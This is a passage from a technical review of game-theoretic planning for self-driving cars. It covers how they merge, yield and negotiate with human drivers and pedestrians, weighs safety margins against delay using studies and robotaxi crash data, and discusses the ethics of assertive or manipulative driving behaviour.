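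*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US road safety agency, compared how nearby drivers responded to a research car on a fixed freeway route when it looked like an ordinary car and when it looked self-driving. Drivers looked at the car for longer and generally took longer to pass it when it looked self-driving, but the study found no significant difference in cut-ins or tailgating. This is mildly reassuring about freeway driving, but drivers passing a car on a freeway rarely have to negotiate with it as they would at a merge in dense traffic.

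### Data that would settle the question

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain too few close conflicts, but researchers can create them safely in a simulator. In *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga et al. had pairs of people approach a merge point in the same simulated world. Each person controlled only their own acceleration, and the pair had to work out who would go first. Encounters like these could make the conflict weight identifiable, because the vehicles get close enough for it to affect what people do. Researchers would still need to check the estimates against real traffic.

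Researchers should vary a robot's appearance and driving style separately to find out whether a model carries over to robots. Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025) did this at a simulated junction where one road had priority. Their automated vehicles either looked like human-driven cars or were recognizably different, and they drove more defensively, less defensively or like a human.

A similar experiment could test the game directly. Researchers would fit the game, the independent version and a level-2 model to encounters between people, then use them unchanged to predict encounters with the robot. If the predictions got worse only when people could recognise the robot, the likely cause would be what people expect of robots. If they got worse whenever the robot drove in an unusual way, the model would not have captured how people respond to unfamiliar driving.

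The robot should also randomly vary how early and how firmly it starts to merge. The researchers could then see which model best predicts how people's responses change with the robot's behavior. Predicting this change matters more for planning than the average error.

Recordings of real robots on the road could supplement this. Chung and colleagues estimated drivers' payoffs from 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars, some of which involved a Waymo directly. The estimated payoffs rarely matched those of a game of chicken. However, they describe how considerately people drive once a lane change is under way, not who gets a contested gap, and Chung and colleagues warn that the dataset contains inaccuracies. Such recordings would be most useful if they followed the same drivers for months, since people who meet robots every day may learn how readily the robots give way.

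## What a safety margin costs in time and progress

A robot that can't be sure how a driver will respond can keep a safety margin by leaving extra distance or time, or by merging only when a collision is very unlikely. Larger gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry at a given speed. In the earlier following-distance example, a car at 20 metres per second had to stay 56.5 metres behind the car in front. If every car did that, and each was 5 metres long, a lane would carry about 1,170 cars an hour. With 30-metre gaps it would carry about 2,060.

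Planners that anticipate people's responses could lose less time to safety margins, because a robot that expects a driver to slow down can enter a gap it would otherwise pass up. Such a planner improves the trade-off between safety and efficiency if it makes more progress without more collisions, but not if it saves time by relying on drivers to respond and collides whenever they don't.

### When merging is worth the risk

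Suppose a crash in the merge game costs the robot C points, and a robot that waits is sure of 1 point because the human then goes first. If the human fails to yield to a merging robot with probability p, merging is worth 3(1 − p) − Cp on average. That is more than 1 only if

p < 2 / (3 + C).

With C = 20 the limit is 8.7%, and with C = 200 it is 1.0%. The earlier limit of 1/8 was for a human whose choice doesn't depend on the robot's. Here the human sees what the robot does, so the gap never goes unused when the robot waits, which makes waiting more valuable.

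The robot has to get p from a model of the human. The table models the human as noisily rational, and each side loses 20 points in a crash. Waiting is now worth less than 1, because the modelled human sometimes yields needlessly to a waiting robot.

| β | Chance that the human holds against a merging robot | Value of merging | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 2.66 | 0.65 |
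| 0.3 | 0.2% | 2.96 | 0.71 |

At β = 0.1 the robot should wait, and at β = 0.3 merging is worth four times as much as waiting. The gap, speeds and payoffs are the same in every row, so the margin the robot needs depends on its confidence in its model of the human.

Raising the crash penalty can make the robot more careful or less careful, depending on whose penalty is raised. If a designer raises it to 200 for the robot alone, the value of merging at β = 0.2 falls from 2.66 to about zero and the robot waits. But if the designer raises it to 200 for both sides, the modelled human fears a crash so much that they hold only about once in 500 million merges, even at β = 0.1. The robot then merges where it used to wait because its model assumes a more cautious human, although real drivers are no more cautious than before.

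Drivers who haven't seen the robot are another problem. With β = 0.3 and a penalty of 200 for the robot alone, merging is worth 2.63. If 2% of drivers are looking elsewhere and hold regardless of what the robot does, merging is worth −1.42, but a robot that learned β from attentive drivers would still merge.

### Adjusting confidence during an encounter

A robot can change its safety margin as it watches the driver. Suppose it starts by giving β = 0.1 and β = 0.3 equal probability. Merging is then worth 1.72 and waiting 0.64, so the robot starts to edge over. If the driver doesn't yield while the robot can still fall back, the probability of β = 0.3 drops from 50% to under 2%. Merging is now worth 0.53 and waiting 0.58, so the robot backs off.

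If the driver yields instead, the probability of β = 0.3 rises only to 53%, and it would take 20 such responses to reach 90%. Holding is about 60 times as likely under the lower β, while yielding is likely under both. The robot's confidence therefore falls quickly and rises slowly, which is safer than the reverse.

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* builds this kind of updating into a safety filter, a separate check that overrides the planner when a collision could become unavoidable. The filter repeats these steps:

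1. Predict the human's possible paths as a leader and as a follower, for several values of β.
2. Compare the predictions with the human's latest movements, and update the probability of each combination of role and β.
3. Discard future paths that are less probable than a chosen threshold.
4. Find the most extreme steering, braking and acceleration in the remaining paths, and recompute the unsafe states on the assumption that the human will do nothing more extreme.

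When neither role fits the human's behavior, the probability shifts to low values of β. Almost every path then passes the threshold, and the filter again protects against the worst case. In tests on recorded traffic, the filter was less conservative than traditional methods.

The filter's weak point is its threshold. With β = 0.3 and a threshold of 1%, the filter would discard the possibility that the human holds, even though the model predicts that this happens in about one merge in 550. New observations may restore the possibility in time for the robot to brake, but the worst-case guarantee no longer covers it.

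### Limiting the probability of getting too close

A chance constraint is a direct limit on risk. The planner may choose any plan for which

P(too close at any point in the plan) ≤ ε,

where the designer sets ε. In the merge game, each value of ε corresponds to a crash cost of C = 2/ε − 3. A limit of 10% implies a cost of only 17 points, and a limit of one in a million implies about 2 million.

Real driving needs limits closer to one in a million. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where its robotaxis operate. A robot that merged into a contested gap once every ten miles, with a 1% chance of a collision each time, would have 1,000 collisions per million miles. With the human's crash penalty at 20, a failure rate of one in a million requires a β of about 0.66. That is hard to tell from a β of 0.3 by observing ordinary traffic, because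 almost everyone yields in both cases. So a robot can't reach this level of safety through prediction alone, and needs to be able to fall back when a prediction fails.

Distributionally robust planning allows for errors in the estimated probability itself. The planner considers every probability within a certain distance of its estimate and plans for the worst of them. A common measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the estimated chance of holding is q, the distance to another value p is

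D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose q is 2%. If the planner allows for distances up to 0.05, the worst case is 7.8%, and with C = 20 the robot still merges. If it allows for distances up to 0.1, the worst case is 10.9% and the robot waits. The robot can reduce the allowance as it collects more data, so a robot new to a city would start cautiously.

*Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a simulated crossing. The robot and a human driver both started 15 metres from the crossing at 20 km/h. The human either braked or drove through, with probabilities that depended on when each vehicle would arrive. The study compared a planner that guarded against both choices, however unlikely, with three that learned the probabilities from different amounts of data and one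 that knew them exactly.

| Planner | Robot crosses first | Breaks the distance limit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against everything | 1.7% | 0% | 188.6 |
| Learned from 1,000 decisions | 50.0% | about 0% | 45.3 |
| Learned from 1 million decisions | 50.3% | 0.12% | 30.5 |
| Learned from 1 billion decisions | 55.9% | 1.22% | 24.4 |
| Knows the true probabilities | 58.8% | 2.92% | 18.9 |

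The first thousand observations of how people respond let the robot cross first in half of cases with almost no added risk, so modeling those responses clearly improved the trade-off between safety and progress. Going from a thousand observations to exact knowledge raised the crossing rate by only 9 percentage points more, and it raised the violation rate by 3.

Breaking the distance limit doesn't necessarily mean a collision, since the limit includes a spare metre. The test also simplified the task for the learning planners, which knew exactly how the human would drive after either choice and only had to learn how likely each choice was. The allowance in this method shrinks with the fourth root of the number of observations, so a thousand times as much data makes it only 5.6 times smaller.

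### Plans that keep a way out

A robot that doesn't know what a driver wants can choose a first step that suits every possibility. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) describes a planner that computes a separate plan for each intention the other party might have, but requires all the plans to begin with the same actions. The plans separate at a branching time, when the robot expects to know which intention is the real one.

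Suppose 80% of drivers will yield, and the robot's payoff is 3 for a successful merge, 1 for waiting and −20 for a crash. Committing to the merge has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6, so waiting is better. The robot could instead edge over, which lowers its payoff by 0.5, then merge if the driver makes room and fall back otherwise. This plan has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.5 = 2.1, which is higher than either fixed plan's, even though the robot knows no more about drivers at the start.

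Some risk remains because a driver who eases off may change their mind after the robot has committed. In this example, the contingency plan beats waiting only if fewer than 6% of the drivers who ease off change their minds, or 0.7% if the crash penalty is 200. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) explains that the planner leaves this risk out by assuming it will know the driver's intention for certain after the branching time. If the branching time is too early, the robot commits on weak evidence, and if it is too late, the robot stays cautious after the driver's intention is obvious.

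With several people around, a single branching time will usually be wrong for someone, because a nearby cyclist may show what they want before a pedestrian further away does. Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, give each person a separate branching time. In 100 simulated encounters between three parties, the robot succeeded in 94% with separate times and 66% with a single one. In encounters where both versions succeeded, separate times also reduced the overall cost of the robot's movements by 15%.

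The number of plans grows quickly, since two people who each have three possible intentions produce nine combinations. Lechardoy and colleagues solve the combinations in parallel and then reconcile the parts they share, which cut the average planning time from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds. A car at 20 metres per second still travels about 9 metres in 0.46 seconds.

### Planning with a safety filter in mind

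A safety filter can override a game-theoretic planner. If the planner starts a merge because it predicts that the human will make room, but the filter assumes that the human won't, the filter will stop the merge. The robot then brakes partway into the lane, which may be worse than never starting. A planner that accounts for its filter can avoid this, for instance by starting to merge earlier or choosing a longer gap.

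It may also take more risks because the filter is there. Suppose that when a driver holds, the filter brakes in time in nine cases out of ten. The robot then gets −1 (1 for falling back, minus 2 for braking hard). In the tenth case it crashes and gets −20. Merging is now worth

3(1 − p) − 0.9p − 2p = 3 − 5.9p,

so the planner merges whenever p is below 34%, where without the filter the limit was 8.7%. With a driver who would hold 20% of the time, a planner that ignores the filter waits. A planner that counts on the filter merges, and crashes in 2% of attempts. The filter has made the second robot less safe with this driver than the first.

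If the driver would hold only 5% of the time, both planners merge and the filter reduces crashes from 5% to 0.5%. A designer could keep that benefit without encouraging extra risk by penalising the planner as heavily for every intervention as for a crash, which restores the 8.7% limit.

### Collision rates alongside travel times

Many studies report only safety or only efficiency, so readers cannot tell a better planner from a more cautious one. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for nine planners trained by reinforcement learning. None of them solves a game, but the results show how safety and speed can vary together. Each planner had to cross a simulated junction while a cyclist ran a red light, one car followed a metre behind and another drove alongside. The cyclist might rush across, yield, or slow down and then go. The table shows five of the nine planners.

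| Planner | How training handled safety | Collision rate | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Penalties in the reward | 44.0% | 14.7 s |
| TRPO | Penalties in the reward | 30.5% | 14.8 s |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Separate limits, weighted equally | 23.0% | 17.9 s |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CRPO | Separate limits, combined by another rule | 16.5% | 16.7 s |
| BAP-SRL | Separate limits, weighted by current danger | 9.0% | 16.9 s |

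At the extremes, BAP-SRL took about two seconds longer than TRPO but collided less than a third as often. BAP-SRL was also both faster and safer than the ordinary PPO-Lagrangian planner. Five of the nine planners were slower and collided more often than at least one other planner, so they could improve on both measures before facing a trade-off.

The average times include only successful runs. If a less cautious planner crashes in the difficult runs, only the easy ones count toward its average, so caution probably adds less than two seconds.

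Among game-theoretic planners, the merging simulations of Zhang, Han and Grammatico remain the clearest comparison of safety and time saved. The car that always assumed it was the leader, and so relied more on other drivers, collided more often than the equilibrium planner at both speeds. It saved noticeable time at the lower speed but almost none at the higher one. A larger margin can also make driving smoother, as in the Washington simulations, where cars that adjusted earlier braked more gently.

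*Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (Nour, Sarkar and Zaki, 2026) simulated a Dublin motorway with one of its four lanes closed. Each merging car played a game with the nearest car behind it in the next lane. For partly automated cars, this reduced near misses from 525 to 343 a minute compared with a standard lane-changing model. For fully automated cars, which the simulation had already set to cooperate more, near misses fell from 288 to 286 a minute.

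These results don't show whether the game improved the trade-off, since Nour and colleagues don't report travel times and the cars may have driven more slowly. The game also planned for both cars in each pair, which removed the risk that the car behind would respond differently than the merging car expected.

### Crashes and hard braking on real roads

Robotaxis have now driven far enough for meaningful crash statistics. The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers. It compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

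In those years, companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people left many of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each report and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about. This judgment is subjective, but they included doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's crash count. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the study doesn't show that the cars drive better than a careful person. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which lowers the number of injuries but not of crashes.

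Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Zipper was still sceptical in January 2026, and *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* answers "We Don't Know". The evidence since then is strong that Waymo's cars are safer on city streets, but the question remains open for other companies because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

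Teoh and colleagues found no sign that other drivers run into Waymo's robotaxis more often than into human-driven cars, as we would expect if the robotaxis stayed safe by braking suddenly. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes no difference.

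Waymo's later figures are less reassuring on this point. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes were down only 48%. A car that never hit the vehicle in front, but was hit from behind as often as anyone else, would show a reduction of about half. If Waymo's cars still hit others as rarely as they did in the insurance institute's data, other drivers now hit them from behind nearly as often as they hit human-driven cars. This inference is rough because the two datasets define crashes differently, but if it holds, caution has neither increased nor much reduced how often other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind.

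Hard braking can hurt people without a collision. Sudden braking or swerving injured at least 24 test drivers for Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, according to US workplace safety records that Richman (2026) describes in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the driver needed 175 days off work. That braking may have prevented something much worse. Other cases had no such benefit, since a Zoox car sometimes braked for an object that wasn't there. The records don't include hours or miles driven, so they can't be used to compare the test drivers' injury rate with that of other professional drivers.

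Zoox's braking has also endangered people outside its cars. The Washington Times (2024) reported that US regulators opened an investigation in 2024 after motorcycles ran into two Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, and the regulators later closed the investigation after concluding that new software had solved the problem, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026). But Richman writes that test drivers said the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

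There is much less evidence about delay than about safety. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists disruption to traffic and emergency services in San Francisco and Dallas but gives no waiting times. The road evidence covers safety but includes no rate of delay per mile to weigh against it.

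### Why crash rates can't isolate the planner

A robotaxi differs from a human driver in almost every way that affects crashes. It watches all directions at once and is never drunk or tired. Its crash rate also depends on its brakes, any safety filter and the streets the company chooses. Zoox's false alarms were perception failures, and no model of human responses would have prevented them. Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software, so no one can tell from them what effect any change to the planner had. Contested merges are a small part of city driving, and a planner could handle them badly without much effect on the overall crash rate.

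To compare planners fairly, a company could install two in identical cars with the same sensors and safety filter, and choose between them at random for each trip. One would anticipate how people respond to the car, and the other would use fixed forecasts of their movements. The company should run both with several sizes of safety margin. Otherwise, one planner might look safer only because its designers had given it a larger margin. If the anticipating planner has fewer collisions at every level of delay, it improves the trade-off between safety and delay.

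Injury crashes are too rare to use for comparing planners. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, a reliable test for a 20% difference would need about 530 million miles with each planner. The combined distance is almost four times what Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. Waymo could instead record how hard other drivers had to brake, how often its own car braked hard, and how long that car and those behind it waited at each contested gap.

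Near misses on ordinary roads wouldn't show what happens when people fail to respond to the robot, because most people do respond. Researchers could test this in a simulator or on a closed track by varying the share of drivers who ignore the robot, for example 0, 1, 5 and 10%, without identifying those drivers to the planner. If collisions rise in step with that share, the planner has been saving time by relying on people to get out of the robot's way. If collisions stay rare and only the delays grow, the robot is detecting unresponsive drivers in time and switching to a more cautious plan.

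## How assertive a robot should be

A robot that always gives way is safe to share a street with, but people who learn this have no reason to wait for it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models crossing the road as a game of chicken and concludes that pedestrians would have the advantage over self-driving cars.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) explains why pedestrians at most crossings today wait for cars even when they have right of way. They would lose far more than the driver in a collision, and they can't be sure the driver is sober and paying attention. Suppose that crossing first saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that they would give up ten million seconds (about four months) to avoid a collision. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below one in a million. Few people would trust an unknown driver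 that far. They might trust a self-driving car that has enough room to brake, because it has no driver who could be drunk or distracted.

Some of this would be good, because pedestrians at a crosswalk often have priority already, and a car that reliably stops lets them use that priority. Millard-Ball thinks city planners could respond either by fencing pedestrians off from the road or by giving them more of the street. But he also expects some people to step out just to force a car to slow down, and self-driving cars to cut in front of one another because they can predict that the other will brake.

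### A small but credible cost

If people take advantage of a car because it always yields, the car could sometimes refuse to yield. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) worked out how often it should refuse, using a model called sequential chicken. A car and a pedestrian move along two lines of squares towards the point where the lines cross. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). If only one slows down, the other passes first. If both make the same choice, they stay level and choose again. If they reach the crossing point level, they collide.

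A simplified version shows where the solution comes from. Let c be the time that a party loses by giving way alone, and V the loss that each expects if they stay level. If the other party slows down with probability p, slowing down costs pV + (1 − p)c on average and going fast costs (1 − p)V. As in the merge game's mixed equilibrium, the two must be equal, which gives

p = (V − c) / (2V − c).

Each party's expected loss at this turn is then V² / (2V − c), which is used as V for the previous turn. The calculation starts with the collision and works backwards.

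With c at 1 second and a collision counted as a loss of 100 seconds, each party has a 7% chance of slowing down nine turns before the end, 22% at eight turns, 42% at six and almost 50% on the last turn. They collide in about one encounter in 200. If a collision counts as a loss of ten million seconds and the approach is long enough, they collide in about one encounter in 20 million. This tiny risk gives the pedestrian a reason to slow down.

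The result depends heavily on what the model leaves out, so it doesn't show that a robot has to hit someone occasionally to make progress. Fox and colleagues say that some chance of a collision is unavoidable when position is the only signal of intent. A right-of-way rule or a clear signal could settle who goes first without that risk. The model also has no option to stop, so two parties who both keep slowing down still collide, whereas on a real street they would both stop and lose a few seconds.

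Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call deliberate collisions unethical and suggest replacing them with smaller, more frequent penalties. In the simplified version, a penalty worth 100 seconds would occur in one encounter in 200, and one worth 3 seconds in one in five. They mention sounding the horn and spraying water at people who block the car on purpose, but they pursue another option, letting the car come close enough to make people uncomfortable. Psychologists' measurements suggest that this discomfort begins at around a metre.

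They also point out that if programmers deliberately let a car hit people, a court might treat a death as premeditated, and that the law on causing the public even slight harm on purpose is unclear. In practice, a car coming too close is unpleasant because it might hit you, and a startled person may stumble into its path. The method from the two-step merge is better. There, the robot sped up early to make yielding the driver's better option, but it could still fall back.

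### What people learn from repeated encounters

A pedestrian who meets a robot only once has to guess how it will behave, but someone who meets robots every day learns what to expect. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where locals cross calmly through traffic because they know what the drivers will do, while tourists hesitate and then dash.

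Suppose a driver in the merge game starts with no idea how robots behave and, after seeing robots wait n times in a row, estimates the chance that a robot will merge as 1/(n + 2). After seven waits the estimate is 1/9, below the 1/8 needed to make yielding worthwhile, and from then on the driver always holds. A series of waits that may each have been sensible can therefore remove the driver's reason to yield.

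Human drivers rarely face this problem, because strangers don't know how they drove yesterday. A robotaxi company faces it because thousands of its cars may run the same software, so what people learn from one car applies to all of them.

If everyone yielded to a self-driving car known for always going first, the car would get 3 points from every merge, compared with 1 for always waiting. But if 1% of people don't yield, and a crash scores −200 points, the average drops to 0.97. The car would hit the people who don't yield, who may include children and people who haven't seen it. The threat can't deter them because they don't know about it.

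People can only exploit robots that they recognise. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that Millard-Ball acknowledges this. Suppose one human driver in a thousand would fail to stop for someone stepping out, and robots always stop. If pedestrians can't tell them apart, the chance that a car won't stop falls to one in a million only when 99.9% of cars are robots. Making robots look like ordinary cars would therefore protect them for a long time, but people wouldn't know which kind they were dealing with. It is already too late to disguise some models, such as Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or mirrors.

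Habits people learn around robots could be dangerous around human drivers. An article in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes simulations in which differences between self-driving and human-driven cars could increase crashes while both share the road.

### Experiments, surveys and a viral video

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the first test of sequential chicken with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving car with a passenger who could stop it instantly. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The pedestrians had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. Soni and Fox told them in writing that the car would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to pass first.

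Pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters and the car 43%. The experimenter moved the car's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after the car won. This produced more close contests, as intended, but also pushed the result towards an even split, so the figures don't show who would win on a street.

People became more likely to slow down as they approached the crossing point, much as the model predicts. In the last metre, however, nearly all of them yielded, whereas the model predicts that they yield about half the time. The model fit their behaviour best when a collision was counted as only as bad as a 3-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that people trusted the passenger to stop the car, or that they were avoiding discomfort as well as contact.

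Earlier experiments support the first explanation. When pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, they were also estimated to be willing to lose only about 3 seconds to avoid a collision, according to Camara and Fox. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, people would accept almost any delay to avoid a collision. In the new experiment, the passenger had to make three emergency stops. All the pedestrians in those stops said they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without one. This is direct evidence that some people act more aggressively when they know a vehicle will stop. But every participant faced the same controller, so the experiment doesn't show whether a car that always yielded would have lost more often.

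*Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* linked a walking simulator to a driving simulator for 32 pairs of people and found that behaviour varied greatly from pair to pair. The drivers were human, but a robot would meet the same variety of pedestrians. A level of assertiveness that suits the average pedestrian could intimidate some and have no effect on others.

Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire, an analysis of video recordings and Millard-Ball's model as evidence that people outside the laboratory may take advantage of cars that always stop, but they don't report how often anyone does. A questionnaire records what people expect to do, and a model can show only that people would benefit from doing so.

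Most people probably know the problem from videos. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a clip, posted on 8 September 2026, in which a man hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of a Cybercab. He then ran alongside the car and tried twice more, but it stopped every time. A Jeep got stuck behind it and changed lanes to get past. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, describes what appears to be the same incident, in daylight in Austin, and recalls earlier videos of people jumping in front of cars operated by Cruise, another robotaxi company.

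These videos show that such behaviour happens, but not how common it is. People share them because they are striking, and rarely post clips of pedestrians waiting at the kerb. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to count every encounter in which someone could have stepped out, including those in which nobody did. Unlike Millard-Ball's pedestrians, the man in Austin wasn't trying to save time. He seems to have wanted to see whether the car would stop, and a more assertive car might have hit him.

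### Giving weight to the other person's reward

Even if nobody exploited robots, designers would still have to decide how much of other people's time a robot may use up to save its own. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, describes how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write it as an angle φ:

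value = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward.

| Orientation | φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Suppose a robot has almost run out of ramp, so it gets 0 instead of 1 if the human goes first. The human gets 3 for going first and 1 for letting the robot in, which gives the robot 3. If the human weights their own payoff by cos(φ) and the robot's by sin(φ), going first is worth 3 cos(φ) to them and letting the robot in is worth cos(φ) + 3 sin(φ). The human therefore lets the robot in if tan(φ) is above 2/3, or φ is above about 34°, which is true of a prosocial driver but not an egoistic one. Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies in which about half of people were prosocial and 40% egoistic.

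Their algorithm estimates each driver's angle by predicting the driver's motion for various angles and comparing the predictions with what the driver does. They tested it on 92 recorded merges on a Los Angeles highway. Compared with a baseline that treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes, modeling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers reduced the squared position error by 5%. Using the best fixed angle for each driver reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%, which corresponds to a reduction of about 13% in distance.

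Most of the gain therefore came from the angle rather than the game. This is good evidence that drivers differ in ways worth estimating, but weaker evidence that they differ in their concern for others. In one merge, the driver behind the gap looked egoistic at first, more prosocial while dropping back to make room, and egoistic again once the other car was in. The angle may largely have reflected the driver slowing down. A fairer test would also let the egoistic model adjust something for each driver, such as the gap they like to keep.

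A designer who can predict people's angles must still decide which angle to give the robot, and using those predictions can make the robot less fair. VentureBeat's *MIT's AI scores driver egotism to make autonomous vehicles more assertive* (2019) describes how a car turning left might wait for an oncoming driver who seems prosocial and then turn in front of them. This is efficient and may be safe, but considerate drivers would lose time to robots more often than selfish ones. The researchers said at the time that the system wasn't ready for public roads.

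### Six levels of selfishness

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested how considerate a robot should be. Their planner chooses actions for both cars to maximise

α × robot's reward + (1 − α) × human's reward,

where α is a selfishness factor. An α of 0.5 corresponds to a prosocial angle of 45°, and 0.6 to about 34°. The robot carries out its own part of the plan and uses the rest as its prediction of the human.

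Twenty-one people used a keyboard to drive a simulated car that had to swap lanes with another car before the road ended. They weren't told that the other car was automated. Each person did 18 trials, with α varying at random among six values. The table shows how often each car failed to reach its lane.

| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fails | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
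| Robot fails | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

Both cars failed least often at a setting of 0.6. People also merged significantly faster at 0.6 than with the fully selfish robot, and the robot did at least as well. But the 325 recorded trials were spread over six settings, so the failure rates are based on very few failures. The robot's rates of 2.1% and 6.7% probably correspond to one and four failures.

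Surprisingly, a robot could reach its own goal more easily by giving weight to the human's. Bansal and colleagues think this happened because the selfish planner assumed that the human was also trying to help the robot. That assumption was false, so the planner had to keep changing its plan. α affected both the robot's goals and its predictions about the human. A planner with selfish goals and accurate predictions might have done just as well for itself, though it might have been worse for the human. Testing this would require separate settings for the robot's goals and its predictions.

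People rated the completely selfless robot (α = 0) the least considerate. Once the human's needs were met, it had no reason to prefer one lane over another, so it wandered between them. Among the other settings, the more selfish the robot was, the less considerate people rated it. People seem to want a robot to have clear aims of its own, so that they can tell what it is doing and when it is making room for them.

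### Steering people for the common good

A robot could also influence drivers to help traffic as a whole. Automated cars can follow one another closely in a platoon, which makes room for more cars, but only if no human-driven cars are between them. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) proposes using a planner like Sadigh's to move human drivers out of the way. For example, an automated car could slow down in front of a driver until the driver gets impatient and changes lanes.

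They calculate that the best arrangement of cars at most doubles road capacity, compared with spreading automated cars evenly over the lanes in random order. That limit assumes that cars have no length and platoons have no gaps. With 5-metre cars, gaps of 10 metres between automated cars and 30 metres otherwise, their formula gives a maximum gain of 21%. Most of this comes from putting automated and human-driven cars in separate lanes. Once the cars are divided among the lanes in the best way, rearranging them within lanes adds at most 6% on a three-lane road. A road authority could get much of the benefit openly, with a sign reserving a lane for automated cars.

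Lazar and colleagues write that such a planner can "manipulate" drivers. The obvious objection is that the driver who changes lanes doesn't know why the car in front slowed down and never agreed to help form a platoon. That driver is worse off, while others benefit. The method also works by provoking impatience, which is undesirable in a driver about to change lanes. And a company can repeat whatever works with every driver its cars meet, which no individual driver could do.

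This would be more troubling if robots learned about individuals. Camara and Fox discuss predicting people's behaviour from their identity, or from their age, gender or clothing. If a robot learned that older people wait longer, it could go first whenever it met one. Camara and Fox point out that identifying individuals may require consent under European data protection law, and that treating people differently by group may conflict with equality law.

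All driving influences other people. Even a car that tries not to influence anyone does so, because its hesitation confuses the people around it. Wang and colleagues define road users as interacting when the possibility of wanting the same space affects their behaviour. They note that traffic law forbids collisions but doesn't specify how drivers in a jam should make gaps for one another, so drivers rely on social norms and small movements.

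A robot can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't make every way of doing so acceptable. A useful test is whether the manoeuvre would still work if the other person knew its purpose. Edging towards a lane with the turn signal on works because the driver behind understands it. Slowing down to annoy someone into changing lanes might fail if they knew what the car was doing. A robot can also be open about its plans and still influence people. Soni and Fox told participants what the car would do, and the participants still often let it go first.

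A reasonable rule would let a robot take the priority that law or clear local custom gives it, and signal early that it intends to go, as long as it can still stop if the other person doesn't respond. The robot shouldn't frighten or inconvenience people to punish them, or choose whom to press based on how considerate or vulnerable they seem. When neither law nor custom settles who goes first, it should count a minute of a stranger's time as much as a minute of its passenger's. The robot will make slower progress under this rule, and how much slower depends on how often people exploit its behavior.

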